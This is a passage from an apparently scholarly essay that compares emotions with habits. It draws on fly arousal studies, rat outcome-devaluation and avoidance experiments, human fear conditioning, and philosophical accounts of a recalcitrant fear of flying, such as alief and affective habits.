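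Arousal alone has no valence, so evidence that the state is negative would help answer the objection. The food patch provides only a little such evidence, because a fly running about for any reason will leave its food. Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, tried to measure arousal and valence separately. They put single male flies into round arenas one centimetre across and tracked each for ten minutes. They used the total distance walked as a measure of arousal, and the tendency to keep close to the wall as a measure of valence. Stressed rodents also keep close to the walls of an open space.

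Heat, electric shocks to the feet and taps on the arena all made the flies keep closer to the wall. In many conditions they also walked more, but when the same flies were shocked again on a second day, they moved towards the wall without walking more. Males that females had rejected for two days kept to the wall, and after a successful mating they moved away from it while walking even more than before. Activating neurons related to reward also reduced wall-following. General arousal would not explain this pattern, so at least some of these states seem to be negative or positive as well as strong or weak.

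A fly can be in a negative state without responding to something bad about an object. Starvation and isolation also drove the flies to the wall, and a hungry fly need not be afraid of anything in the arena. Adolphs separates hunger from emotion because hunger is not about a stimulus in the environment. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that wall-following is partly exploration of the boundary.

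A different kind of experiment could show whether a single state produces the various responses. Anderson and Adolphs draw a comparison with the discovery of the fly's daily clock. When researchers altered a component of the clock, many daily rhythms changed together, but when they altered one of its outputs, only that rhythm changed. If fear is a central state, changing it should likewise shift running, freezing and feeding in parallel. Researchers have already found a small cluster of neurons in flies that raises or lowers several kinds of aggressive behaviour at once. A parallel shift in these fear responses would be good evidence for the third mark, though a general arousal system might produce the same result.

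Whether to call the flies' state an emotion depends partly on the definition. *Animal emotion* notes that Anderson and Adolphs define emotion very broadly, and that which animals count as having it varies with the definition. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* reports that LeDoux prefers to avoid the word for other species and speaks instead of "survival circuits" that detect and respond to challenges. Under either description, the flies behave the same way, and their state builds up, dies away and affects several activities. On coordination and episodes, it therefore falls somewhere between a startle and a man's fear of dogs.

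The fly experiment provides little evidence on the other two marks because it varied the number of shadows but not how dangerous they were. A better test would keep the shadows the same and change the danger, for instance by giving the flies a place to hide. If the flies were then calmer under the shadows, and grew alarmed again when the hiding place was blocked, it would be harder to explain their behaviour by the number of shadows alone.

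## Rats that press levers and avoid shocks: habit separated from desire and fear

A startle needs no training, whereas a habit develops from something an animal has done many times, often because it wanted something. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and knows how to get it, or only because pressing in that box has brought food before. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so watching it press can't show which is right. Psychologists found a way to distinguish them by making the food unappealing.

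### Spoiling the food

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while pellets of the other kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others the free kind. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

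The final stage had to be run without food. If a press had delivered a pellet the rat now found disgusting, the rat could have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. Without any pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces sugar and that sugar is now disgusting. The free pellets provided a control, because every rat had been ill and had lost its taste for something.

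Rats pressed a lever less when experimenters had spoiled the food earned by pressing than when they had spoiled the free food. The rats' pressing therefore depended on wanting the food it earned. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the laboratory rat "fits the teleological model" (quoted in *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*), meaning that it acts for the sake of a goal.

This procedure is called outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that rats with moderate training press less for a devalued food, but rats with extensive training go on pressing for it. For these rats, the sight of the box and the lever seems enough to trigger the action, which makes it a habit in the narrow sense.

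Even the rats that passed the test did not stop pressing completely. This is puzzling if every action must be either goal-directed or habitual, because a purely goal-directed rat should stop and a purely habitual one should carry on as before. Dickinson and his colleagues suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* resolves the puzzle by applying the distinction to processes instead of actions, so that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can both contribute to the same lever press.

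### Stored values and plans

A small calculation shows why one process would miss the news about the food and the other would not. Suppose a rat keeps a single number, Q, for how good it is to press the lever. After each press, Q moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r that the rat has just received:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

If Q starts at 0 and every press brings food worth 1, Q rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. After n rewarded presses it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.88 after 20. If the experimenters spoil the food while the lever is out of reach, Q stays at 0.88, because only a press can change it. When the lever comes back, the rat presses as readily as before. Its unrewarded presses during the test slowly lower Q, but they would lower it just as fast if the food were still good.

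A planner stores the chance that a press will produce food separately from the food's current worth, and multiplies the two to get the value of pressing. After 20 rewarded presses, the chance is close to 1, so if the food is worth 1, pressing is worth about 1. Once the food makes the rat sick, the food's worth drops to 0, and so does the value of pressing, even before the rat touches the lever again. If the rat had instead eaten its fill and the food were worth 0.4, pressing would be worth about 0.4.

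Researchers call learning of the first kind model-free and planning of the second kind model-based, because the planner uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* compares the planner to a hungry mouse working out how to get through a maze to the room with the tastiest cheese. A model-free learner uses only which actions have been rewarded before.

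A rat that draws on both a plan and a stored value would behave like Dickinson's rats. Suppose its tendency to press is 70% plan and 30% stored value. Before the food is spoiled, the tendency is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.96. Afterwards the plan contributes nothing and the tendency is 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.26, so a little over a quarter of the pressing would remain. On this view, long training shifts weight from the plan to the stored value.

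### Habits without values

A stored value is out of date after devaluation, but it still records how good something was. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a rival model in which habits store no values and grow by repetition alone. In a simple version, a habit strength H moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each time the rat presses, whether or not food arrives. After 20 rewarded presses, H is 0.88, the same as the stored value Q. If the lever then delivers nothing for another 20 presses, Q falls to about 0.11 and H rises to about 0.99. The full model also needs a planner to start the rat pressing and to draw it towards other activities when the food stops.

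These models differ on how far a habit falls short of evaluative sensitivity, the second proposed mark of an emotional disposition. A stored value responds to good and bad, but only after the animal has acted and felt the result. A habit that grows by repetition never responds to them, and the planner can at most override it.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial in a journal's special issue, gives two points in favour of the stored-value account. Habits and model-free learning both reflect past rewards instead of current goals, and both come from acting, unlike classical conditioning, in which an animal passively learns that one event predicts another. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a review of research on people, finds little in common between model-free learning and habits, which by definition do not depend on outcomes. A dog that gets a treat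 whenever it obeys will obey more often. Model-free learning captures this well, but the behaviour it produces depends entirely on the value of the treats.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested the connection between model-based learning and habits with 90 people online in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. On each turn, a participant paid one cent to choose between two pictures. Each choice led to its own second picture 70% of the time and to the other choice's second picture 30% of the time, and the second picture sometimes paid out a coin. How people respond after seeing the less likely picture shows how they are learning. If that picture pays, a model-free learner repeats the choice. A model-based learner, who plans ahead, tends to switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead to the picture that paid.

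After 200 turns, participants learned that their container for either gold or silver coins was full, so more coins of that colour would be worthless. The sensible response was to stop paying to choose in that colour's game. People who had planned more during training adapted better. But their tendency to repeat rewarded choices, the sign of stored values, had no detectable relation to how well they adapted. Planning seemed to protect people from habits, but the study found no evidence that stored values produced those habits.

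This result fits the repetition model better, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* gives it some further support. In that study, people tended to repeat sequences of actions simply because they had performed them before, and this bias reduced goal-directed control as repetitions increased. The study presents the bias only as a possible contributor to habits.

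Repetition cannot explain everything. Several attempts to show that rats were sensitive to devaluation failed before Adams and Dickinson succeeded in 1981, and Perez and Dickinson trace the difference to how the rats earned their food. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. If the chance is one in ten, a rat earns about one pellet a minute by pressing 10 times a minute and two by pressing 20 times. The earlier studies used interval schedules, in which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, as nectar builds up again in a flower. If that takes a minute on average, pressing 20 times a minute earns hardly more than pressing 10 times.

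In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules, matching either the chance that a press would produce food or the overall rate of food. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. Yet the interval-trained rats pressed more slowly, so they should have been less habitual if only the number of repetitions mattered. Dickinson's explanation is that an animal learns what its action achieves by noticing that more pressing brings more food, and an interval schedule largely hides this connection. Having a choice also seems to keep pressing sensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers that produced different foods, and devaluation still reduced their pressing, even when only one lever was present at the test. A defender of the repetition model can accept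 these results by saying that the schedule weakens the planner and leaves an ordinary habit in control.

### Five failures with people

If practice turns actions into habits, researchers should be able to create a habit in the laboratory by making people practise. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had done so. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack.

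De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's.

| What people worked for or avoided | Participants | Shorter and longer training | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to either wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Unpleasant noise in either ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
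| Coins on a screen | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks of 20 seconds | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

Longer training did not make people more habitual in any of the experiments. Participants usually adapted well. In the shock experiment, for example, they reduced their presses for the disconnected wrist by 74% and for the other wrist by only 2%.

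Some of these failures are more informative than others. The shock and noise experiments hardly favoured either conclusion, and in the noise experiment the people who trained on two days were, if anything, more flexible than those who did half as much. The coin experiment and the first snack experiment are more telling, since their results were about four times as likely if longer training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. Even so, three days is short compared with the years in which a person might cross the road at the same house every morning, and participants could hardly overlook an experimenter unplugging a wire from their arm.

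*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that some researchers have since stopped trying to create habits and instead estimate how model-free a person's choices are in games like the one with the gold and silver coins. This avoids the practical difficulty of creating habits, but it assumes the stored-value account, which the same review rejects.

A person or animal may keep responding for a worthless outcome because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak, and Gillan and colleagues point out that a devaluation test alone cannot distinguish the two. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on these tests. De Wit and colleagues think this may reflect a problem with goal-directed control rather than the unusually strong habits it first seemed to show. Failing a devaluation test shows that behaviour is insensitive to the outcome's present value,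 but not what is driving it instead.

### Avoidance with less fear

Experiments with food rewards separate habit from desire. To separate habit from fear, researchers studied animals that had learned to avoid shocks. A light or sound warns that a shock is coming, and the animal can prevent it by pressing a lever or moving to another part of the box. The natural explanation is that the animal acts because the warning frightens it. O. H. Mowrer included this idea in his two-factor theory, which holds that an animal first learns to fear the warning, and that relief when the fear subsides then rewards whatever it did to avoid the shock.

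*Avoidance learning*, a review of the theories, describes an early experiment by Solomon and colleagues which suggested that avoidance can continue after fear has faded. Dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then sounded the buzzer many times without any shock, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shock device had been switched off for good. Solomon noted that dogs in this kind of training "learn to relax" when they hear the warning.

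In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black measured rats' fear separately from their avoidance. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) describes the experiment. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then, in a different box, they heard a sound that warned of a shock they could avoid. Different groups trained until they had avoided the shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. Finally, the rats returned to the lever, and the experimenters played the warning sound while the rats pressed for food.

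A frightened rat presses less, so researchers can measure fear by how much pressing falls during the sound. They usually divide the number of presses during the sound by the total for that period and an equal period just before it. A rat that presses 20 times before the sound and 20 times during it scores 0.5, which means the sound had no effect. One that presses 20 times and then 5 scores 0.2, and one that stops completely scores 0. Pressing fell less in the rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row than in rats with less training. The practised rats were apparently less afraid of the warning, although they had become good at acting on it.

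Oleson and Cheer saw a similar split from one trial to the next. Their rats had two seconds after a light came on to press a lever and prevent a shock. Once the rats were succeeding about half the time, they tended either to go straight to the lever or to hesitate, apparently frozen with fear. When they went straight to the lever, dopamine release in a part of the brain involved in motivation rose as the light came on. When they hesitated, it dropped, as it also did when a sound signalled a shock that rats could not escape. Fear seemed to hinder the avoidance it was supposed to drive. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, report that about a quarter of rats freeze so much in the standard procedure that they avoid shocks poorly. With longer warnings, all the rats froze less and learned to avoid every shock.

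These findings also suggest a weakness in the 1963 measure. Rats in avoidance training have to learn not to freeze, so they might go on pressing for food while still afraid. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its rats learned to avoid shocks by getting onto a platform, and trained for either 8 or 20 days. The researchers then blocked the platform with a transparent barrier and played the warning tone without shocks. Both groups froze about equally at first, but over the next four days the freezing faded much less in the rats that had trained for longer. Even if the longer training had reduced their fear, the fear returned when they could not get onto the platform.

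In people, fear can last through long practice even when they are free to act. In *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training*, Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024) had 24 volunteers press a button to cancel a shock, over 30 presentations of each signal. The button worked only 80% of the time, so volunteers still had reason to worry after pressing it in time, and their defensive reactions persisted. This need not conflict with the result from 1963. If fear follows danger, it should fade when avoidance is reliable and remain when avoidance sometimes fails. But Kamin's rats do not fit this explanation perfectly, because they heard the sound again in a box where they had no practised way to avoid a shock. A careful assessment of the danger might have made them more afraid.

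Fear and avoidance can therefore vary separately, but this does not show that the avoidance is a habit. Solomon's dogs might have jumped calmly because they expected jumping to keep them safe. Since they always jumped, they had little chance to discover that the shock was gone. Someone who calmly locks the front door every night may do so for a good reason, out of habit, or both.

### Fear that keeps up with its cause

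Robert Rescorla ran a similar test on fear before Adams and Dickinson ran theirs on lever pressing. *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific* (Robinson and Trask, 2026) describes his 1973 experiment, in which animals learned that a light came before a loud noise and came to fear the light. Rescorla then played the noise repeatedly without the light until it hardly startled them. When he later turned on the light alone, these animals showed less fear of it than animals that had not got used to the noise.

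A stored value for the light would not have changed, because nothing had happened in the light's presence to update it. We would expect this result if the animals combined what the light predicted with how bad that event now was. Peter Holland found a similar effect with food. He taught animals that a signal predicted food, then paired the food with illness, and they responded less to the signal.

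Conditioned fear can thus be sensitive to a change in value that the animal learns about elsewhere, as the second mark would require. A simpler explanation, though, is that the light just calls up a memory of the noise, and the memory produces a weaker version of whatever reaction the noise itself produces at the time. If so, an animal that came to react less to the noise would also react less to the light, without assessing any danger. This would still be more flexible than a habit, but less flexible than people usually mean when they say that fear responds to danger.

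The effect also has limits. Animals do not get used to painful shocks as they do to noise, so Robinson and Trask used weaker shocks. They gave rats four pairings of a sound with a strong shock, and the next day gave some of them ten weak shocks without the sound. These rats later froze at the sound as much as the others. Each group had only eight rats, but the data were about 23 times as likely if the weak shocks had no effect as if they had one. Perhaps the rats took a weak shock to be a different event from a strong one, whereas Rescorla's animals had got used to the same noise that the light predicted. The failure is not general, because in earlier work from the same research group, weak shocks in a new place did reduce rats' fear of the place where they had received strong ones.

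In people, the answer depends on how researchers measure fear. *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 131 volunteers learned that one of two shapes on a screen could come with a shock to the wrist. The researchers then told some participants that the shock would now be weak, removed the electrodes from others without comment, and removed them from a third group while telling them that no shock could follow. The key test was the shape's first appearance after this change, before anyone could learn from new experience. The researchers measured how much participants' palms sweated, using skin conductance, and how strongly they blinked at a sudden noise, since fear strengthens the startle. Sweating mostly reflected the change at once, while the startle partly reflected the change and partly past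 experience.

So when a person is told that a threat has gone, her skin response can reflect the news while her blink response stays partly heightened. This complicates the third mark as well as the second, because the responses that make up fear do not all change together. Removing an electrode also differs from weakening the shock, since the first changes only how likely the shock is and the second only how unpleasant it would be. A planner would multiply likelihood by unpleasantness and might reach the same result either way, so a study has to change the unpleasantness itself to show that a response is sensitive to it.

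### The value of an outcome and the value of an object

Outcome devaluation tests the relation between an action and its outcome, while the second mark concerns the relation between an emotion and what it is about, so the test does not separate emotion from habit. A rat can want a pellet, press a lever for it, and stop when the pellet makes it sick, without being afraid of or angry at anything. Ordinary shopping is also sensitive to outcomes, but that does not make it an emotional disposition.

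The father who is angry about his wrecked car also illustrates the difference. He has worked out how much of the repair his son could pay for by Christmas. If the insurers agree to cover the whole bill, the plan loses its point and he may drop it, as a goal-directed agent should. But he still has the same reason to be angry, because his son took the car without asking. If he instead learned that his son was rushing an injured neighbour to hospital, his anger might end, even though somebody would still have to pay for the repair.

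Experiments on avoidance tend to change the two values at once. When de Wit's team disconnected the shock device from one wrist, they removed the danger and also made the pedal pointless. A participant who stopped pressing might have done so because she was no longer afraid or because she saw that there was nothing left to prevent. An experimenter could separate these explanations by leaving the shock in place and disabling the pedal. A person who understood this would soon stop pressing, though she would have at least as much reason to be afraid. Rescorla's experiment avoids the problem because his animals did not have to do anything, so only the value of the noise they feared changed.

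Behaviour can also be insensitive to its outcome while the accompanying emotion still responds to circumstances. Someone may keep checking a back door out of habit after the locks have been changed, while her fear of burglars rises and falls sensibly with news from the neighbourhood. Similarly, a reward-trained machine's response to devaluation would not by itself show whether it has anything like fear.

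## Fear of flying in a person who knows the flight is safe

A rat with a strong habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A passenger who is afraid of flying can seem just as unaffected by what she has learned. She has read the safety figures and believes them, but once seated, she sweats, her mouth goes dry and she reads the same paragraph four times. *The Case of a Fear of Flying* (2017) observes that showing such a person more statistics does little to calm her.

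Her fear is a recalcitrant emotion, which *The significance of recalcitrant emotion* (D'Arms and Jacobson, 2003) defines as one that persists despite the person's making a judgement in tension with it. Three of the proposed marks seem to be present. She is afraid of the flight, the fear affects her body, thoughts and plans, and it builds from the departure gate onwards and ends some time after landing. Evaluative sensitivity is in doubt, because her fear does not seem to follow what she knows about the danger. If the smell of the cabin and the noise of the engines set it off regardless of what she knows, it looks a lot like a nervous habit. Suppose she also drums her fingers on the armrest, as she does whenever she has to sit and wait. If emotional dispositions are distinct from habits, something should distinguish her fear from the drumming.

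### Whether she believes it

The passenger's fear would not conflict with her beliefs if she did not really think the flight was safe. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Ryle's view that someone who believes the ice is thin will tend to shudder and imagine disasters, as well as say that it is thin. By that standard, the passenger's sweating and imagining wreckage count towards a belief that the plane is dangerous. Some fearful flyers may well half suspect that the safety figures leave something out.

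Gendler argues in *Alief and Belief* (2007) that doubt cannot explain every such case. Her example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway extending 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Soon after it opened in 2007, a reporter saw a woman clutching the side with one hand and a security guard with the other. Gendler points out that nobody would step onto the glass with any real doubt that it would hold. Visitors would also bet on its safety, and they are not hoping for luck like someone playing Russian roulette. The passenger shows similar confidence if she takes her children on board and has already booked next year's flights.

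Theories that identify emotions with judgements have a related problem, since they imply that the fearful passenger judges both that she is in danger and that she is not. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, reports a consensus that this overstates her irrationality. Someone who sincerely asserted both things would be badly confused, but the passenger knows that she thinks the flight is safe and only wishes she felt that way.

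### A fear that can be mistaken

If the flight is safe, the passenger's fear is unfitting, and she can admit that there is nothing to be afraid of. The fear can be mistaken because it presents the flight as dangerous, even though she judges it safe. Her habit of drumming her fingers may annoy the man in the next seat, but it cannot be mistaken, and it would make no sense to tell her that there is nothing to drum her fingers about. Laasik, in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, reports that the philosopher Sabine Döring takes the conflict between such an emotion and a judgement to be rational and not merely psychological. The drumming may conflict with the passenger's wish to sit still, but it does not conflict with anything she believes.

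Philosophers disagree about whether the frightened passenger is also irrational. On Michael Brady's account, as Armitage explains it, fear prepares her to act and makes her look out for threats, which inclines her to believe she is in danger. Since she has already decided that she isn't, this wastes her attention and pushes her towards a belief she has good reason to reject. Armitage objects that a mere inclination is not irrational. Someone watching a campfire may feel a passing urge to put a hand in the flames without being irrational, and a passenger who boards despite her fear seems to deserve credit.

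According to Armitage, Döring holds in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?* (2015) that the fear itself is not irrational. The passenger becomes irrational if she acts on it, for instance by paying more for a slower train when she thinks she ought to fly. She is also irrational if she lets the fear influence her reasoning, by which Döring means judging that she is in danger after all.

Armitage replies that fear can influence a passenger's reasoning without changing her belief that the flight is safe. The passenger recalls the flight attendant's instructions, looks for the nearest exit and works out what she would do in a crash. She can treat the danger as real while she plans without judging that it is, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent while believing him guilty. The lawyer has a professional reason to do this. Armitage argues that the passenger has no comparable reason,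 because she thinks there is no danger to prepare for, and that her planning is therefore irrational in a practical way. This criticism seems too strict about finding the exit, which airlines ask all passengers to do. It is more convincing if she keeps rehearsing the evacuation during the flight.

The passenger's fear leads her to plan, which is a second way it differs from the drumming. But neither difference establishes evaluative sensitivity, because her fear might present every flight as dangerous without ever responding to how dangerous the flight is. Similarly, a stopped clock can be wrong because it shows a time, but its hands don't move as the time changes.

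### Turbulence and statistics

A passenger's fear of flying may be mild in calm air, rise when the plane drops suddenly, and ease when the captain says that the rough weather is behind them. Such a fear responds to signs of danger, although safety statistics don't reduce it.

But if a sudden drop frightens her only in the way a bang startles her, she may have something like a reflex with several triggers. As with the flies, a better test would keep the stimulus the same and change its meaning. She might enjoy an equal drop on a fairground ride, or stay calm while the plane jolts over a rough taxiway. She might also be terrified in smooth air because two attendants have abandoned the trolley and are whispering. If her fear changed in these ways, then unlike the drumming, it would depend on what events seemed to mean for her safety.

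Stemerding and colleagues found in their shock experiment that words can also reduce fear, though they reduce some parts of it more than others. So the passenger's fear might respond to only some kinds of information, and some parts of it might respond more than the rest. On this reply, a phobia is a badly calibrated fear. It responds too strongly to some signs of danger and fails to respond to evidence of safety, whereas a nervous habit does not vary with danger at all.

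### Alief

Gendler argues instead that visitors to the Skywalk believe the glass is safe but "alieve" that they are somewhere high and dangerous and should get off. An alief is typically a mental state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move, linked by association so that they tend to occur together. The sight of the drop brings dread and an urge to step back, whatever the visitor believes about the glass.

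An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues shows how crude such associations can be. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled the bottles themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with the word "not" before a skull and crossbones. People were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, though less so than with an earlier label that identified the sugar as cyanide. Safety figures may have a similar effect on the passenger, because even a sentence about how rarely planes crash makes her think of a crash.

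Gendler also uses alief to explain an action that has little to do with fear. She had left her wallet at home, several hundred miles away, and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she had no wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money away. This is close to a habit in the narrow sense, because a familiar situation prompted a familiar action that had become pointless. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008) describes an alief as roughly an "innate or habitual propensity" to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. If fear of flying is an alief, it belongs to the same category as searching for the missing wallet.

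Gendler thinks something is amiss when a person's aliefs conflict with her beliefs, but not when she imagines what she does not believe. This criticism applies to reaching for the wallet as much as to the fear of flying. But the fear can also be criticized for presenting the flight as dangerous when it is not, whereas reaching for the wallet, though pointless, did not present anything as dangerous or wrong. Alief may therefore explain why both responses persist without showing that they are alike in other respects.

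The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but will walk under one without worrying when they are about to miss a train. He concluded that they only half believed in the bad luck. Gendler replies that her own cases are different, because she would cross a glass bridge to rescue her child but would still shudder. The passenger's fear may be similar. She might board a plane to see a dying parent and be as frightened as ever. Such persistence does not distinguish emotions from habits, however, since people also drum their fingers through important job interviews.

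Alief explains the passenger's dread at a sudden drop better than it explains what she does in the weeks before the flight. She may read about the airline's maintenance record and pick a seat near an exit. Gendler describes aliefs as activating behaviour directly, but these choices take some reasoning about a possible accident. Booking a train instead would be weaker evidence that she was acting from fear, because she might just want to avoid a miserable flight.

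### Affective habits

These replies use "habit" in the narrow sense, which followers of the American philosopher John Dewey reject. Candiotto and Dreon (2021), in *Affective Scaffoldings as Habits*, draw on Dewey to describe affective habits as relatively stable, more or less flexible ways of channelling feeling. They imagine an Italian who is suspicious of an unfamiliar Indian dish, partly because she grew up in a closed community and partly because unusual food has upset her stomach before. Another Italian, whose mother loved Indian cooking, is curious and excited. The dish is new to both of them, so neither is repeating an earlier response to it.

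A fear of flying could be an affective habit in this sense. The passenger might have picked up a way of noticing, interpreting and feeling from a parent who gripped her hand at every take-off. Candiotto and Dreon also hold that such habits change when a person's body or circumstances change, and not by willpower alone. This fits a passenger who stays afraid after hearing the arguments but might become calmer after a year of uneventful flights.

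Dewey also thought that emotion can arise when a habit breaks down. In one of Candiotto and Dreon's examples, a lecturer is about to show her slides when the Wi-Fi fails. Her usual routine no longer works, and she feels anxious and embarrassed. If this makes her notice how much she relies on fixed formulas, she may change the way she teaches. Flying can also disrupt routines. Someone who calms herself in a car by slowing down or pulling over can't do either on a plane.

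This idea explains some emotional episodes, but it relies on a contrast between the emotion and the routine that failed. It also does not easily explain why a consultant who has flown every Monday for ten years has dreaded it every time, since her routine for flying is well practised and seldom fails. Candiotto and Dreon could say that the dread has become an affective habit of its own, but then a breakdown no longer explains why she feels it each Monday.

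### Habits of attention

Monteleone (2013), in *Feeling in Character*, locates habit in what an emotional person attends to. In one example, Phyllis is angry because a friend has stood her up. She attends to the friend's absence, where the friend might be, and the conversation in which they made the plan. Through experience, these steps have become a routine she follows without intending to, and together they amount to recognizing an injury. Monteleone compares her to an art expert who once had to direct her attention to line, colour and composition, and now attends to them even when distracted. A fearful passenger may likewise check the sound of the engines, the wing and the attendants' faces without deciding to.

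Such routines might explain emotions that conflict with everything the person believes. Monteleone opposes the view that a recalcitrant emotion depends on a consideration the person accepts but thinks is outweighed. On that view, the passenger could grant, for example, that being six miles up in a metal tube is dangerous on the face of it. Monteleone's counterexample is Vera, who dreams that she ran a red light and killed a child. The next day she cries at the sight of a small child and looks apologetically at its parents, though she knows there was no accident. Because she does not believe she did anything, she accepts no reason for guilt that other reasons could outweigh. However, her guilt lasts only about a day, so it may be a poor model for a phobia that lasts for decades.

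Monteleone treats emotional attention as habituated, but argues that it differs from a compulsion because it manifests a concern. A concern is a lasting disposition to bring something about and to notice when it still needs doing, such as a parent's concern for a child's well-being. The passenger watches the wing because she wants to stay alive. Monteleone contrasts this kind of attention with Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to work the switch of every radio he comes across, although he sees no good in it. The man's urge is detached from everything else he wants. The passenger's drumming seems detached in the same way, so the distinction also separates emotional attention from the kind of habit to which her fear might have been reduced.

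It is less clear that practice creates these routines. Monteleone holds that pleasure or the absence of pain strengthens a habit and that pain weakens it, yet fear on a plane is unpleasant. Perhaps relief after each safe landing strengthens the routine. But *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* describes Jane, who cannot get rid of her fear of dogs after one bit her in childhood, and is afraid even of a puppy she knows to be harmless. Her fear began with a single bite, which can hardly count as practice.

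### Whether habits have only one track

In *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, Huffermann (2024) argues that Ryle was wrong to call habits single-track, because no animal ever repeats an action exactly. In a 1930 study, the Soviet neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein analysed the movements of professional blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. The hammer followed much the same path each time, but the blacksmiths' joint angles varied a great deal. Habitual smokers also adapt, for instance by not smoking at a funeral. Huffermann concludes that habits are a form of intelligent behaviour, though some are more intelligent than others.

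Blacksmiths are skilled workers, as Huffermann acknowledges, but later studies found similar variation in other tasks after long practice. A more serious problem is that the blacksmith's joints move differently from stroke to stroke but every stroke ends in the same sort of blow, whereas the passenger's nausea, her choice of seat and her short temper in the taxi are different kinds of manifestation. Huffermann anticipates the objection that habits vary too little to be intelligent, and calls it ad hoc unless it comes with a fuller account of intelligence, but counting different kinds of manifestation does not require a theory of intelligence.

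The narrow sense of "habit", which Huffermann quotes from the psychologists Wood and Rünger, does not require uniform movements either. A rat could press the lever with either paw or its nose and still be acting out of habit if it kept pressing for spoiled food.

Tsai (2022), in *Habit*, defends Ryle by defining a habit as an acquired disposition whose manifestations are repeated, automatic and uniform. Nathan Brett had objected that a dentist can make it a habit to wash his hands with great care. Tsai replies that the habit may lie in starting to wash, not in each movement that follows. Someone who plays tennis twice a week out of habit need not play every stroke out of habit. Monteleone's routines may work in the same way. The passenger may look out of the window from habit whenever the engines change pitch, but then pay close attention to what she sees and respond differently if the wing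 is on fire.

Tsai also cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler, who observed that repetition strengthens a practical habit while dulling the feelings that prompted it. Solomon's dogs fit this pattern because they relaxed as they kept jumping, but the consultant who dreads every Monday flight does not. Repeated flying might calm another passenger, but that would mean her fear had faded, not that it had become easier to perform.

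Tsai presents the Rylean definition partly as a proposal for improving the concept of habit, and Dewey's followers can propose a wider one. If every acquired and fairly stable way of responding is a habit, then fear of flying and playing the piano are both habits. The passenger's fear and her finger-drumming would also both be habits, but they would still differ. Her fear is about the flight, may vary with signs of danger and affects her plans, while the drumming only moves her fingers. The wider definition does correct the idea that nothing habitual can belong to an emotion. Her hand may reach for the armrest at the seat-belt chime as automatically as it drums on it.

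A phobia can also leave a narrow habit behind. Suppose a woman who is afraid of flying takes the train to Milan every spring for twenty years, until she books it without thinking of planes. One year the line is closed for repairs. If she cheerfully books a flight, her habit of avoiding planes has outlasted her fear. If she starts to sleep badly and wonder about the weather over the Alps, the fear was probably dormant all along.

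## A mountaineer on ice and an actor playing rage: skill compared with emotion

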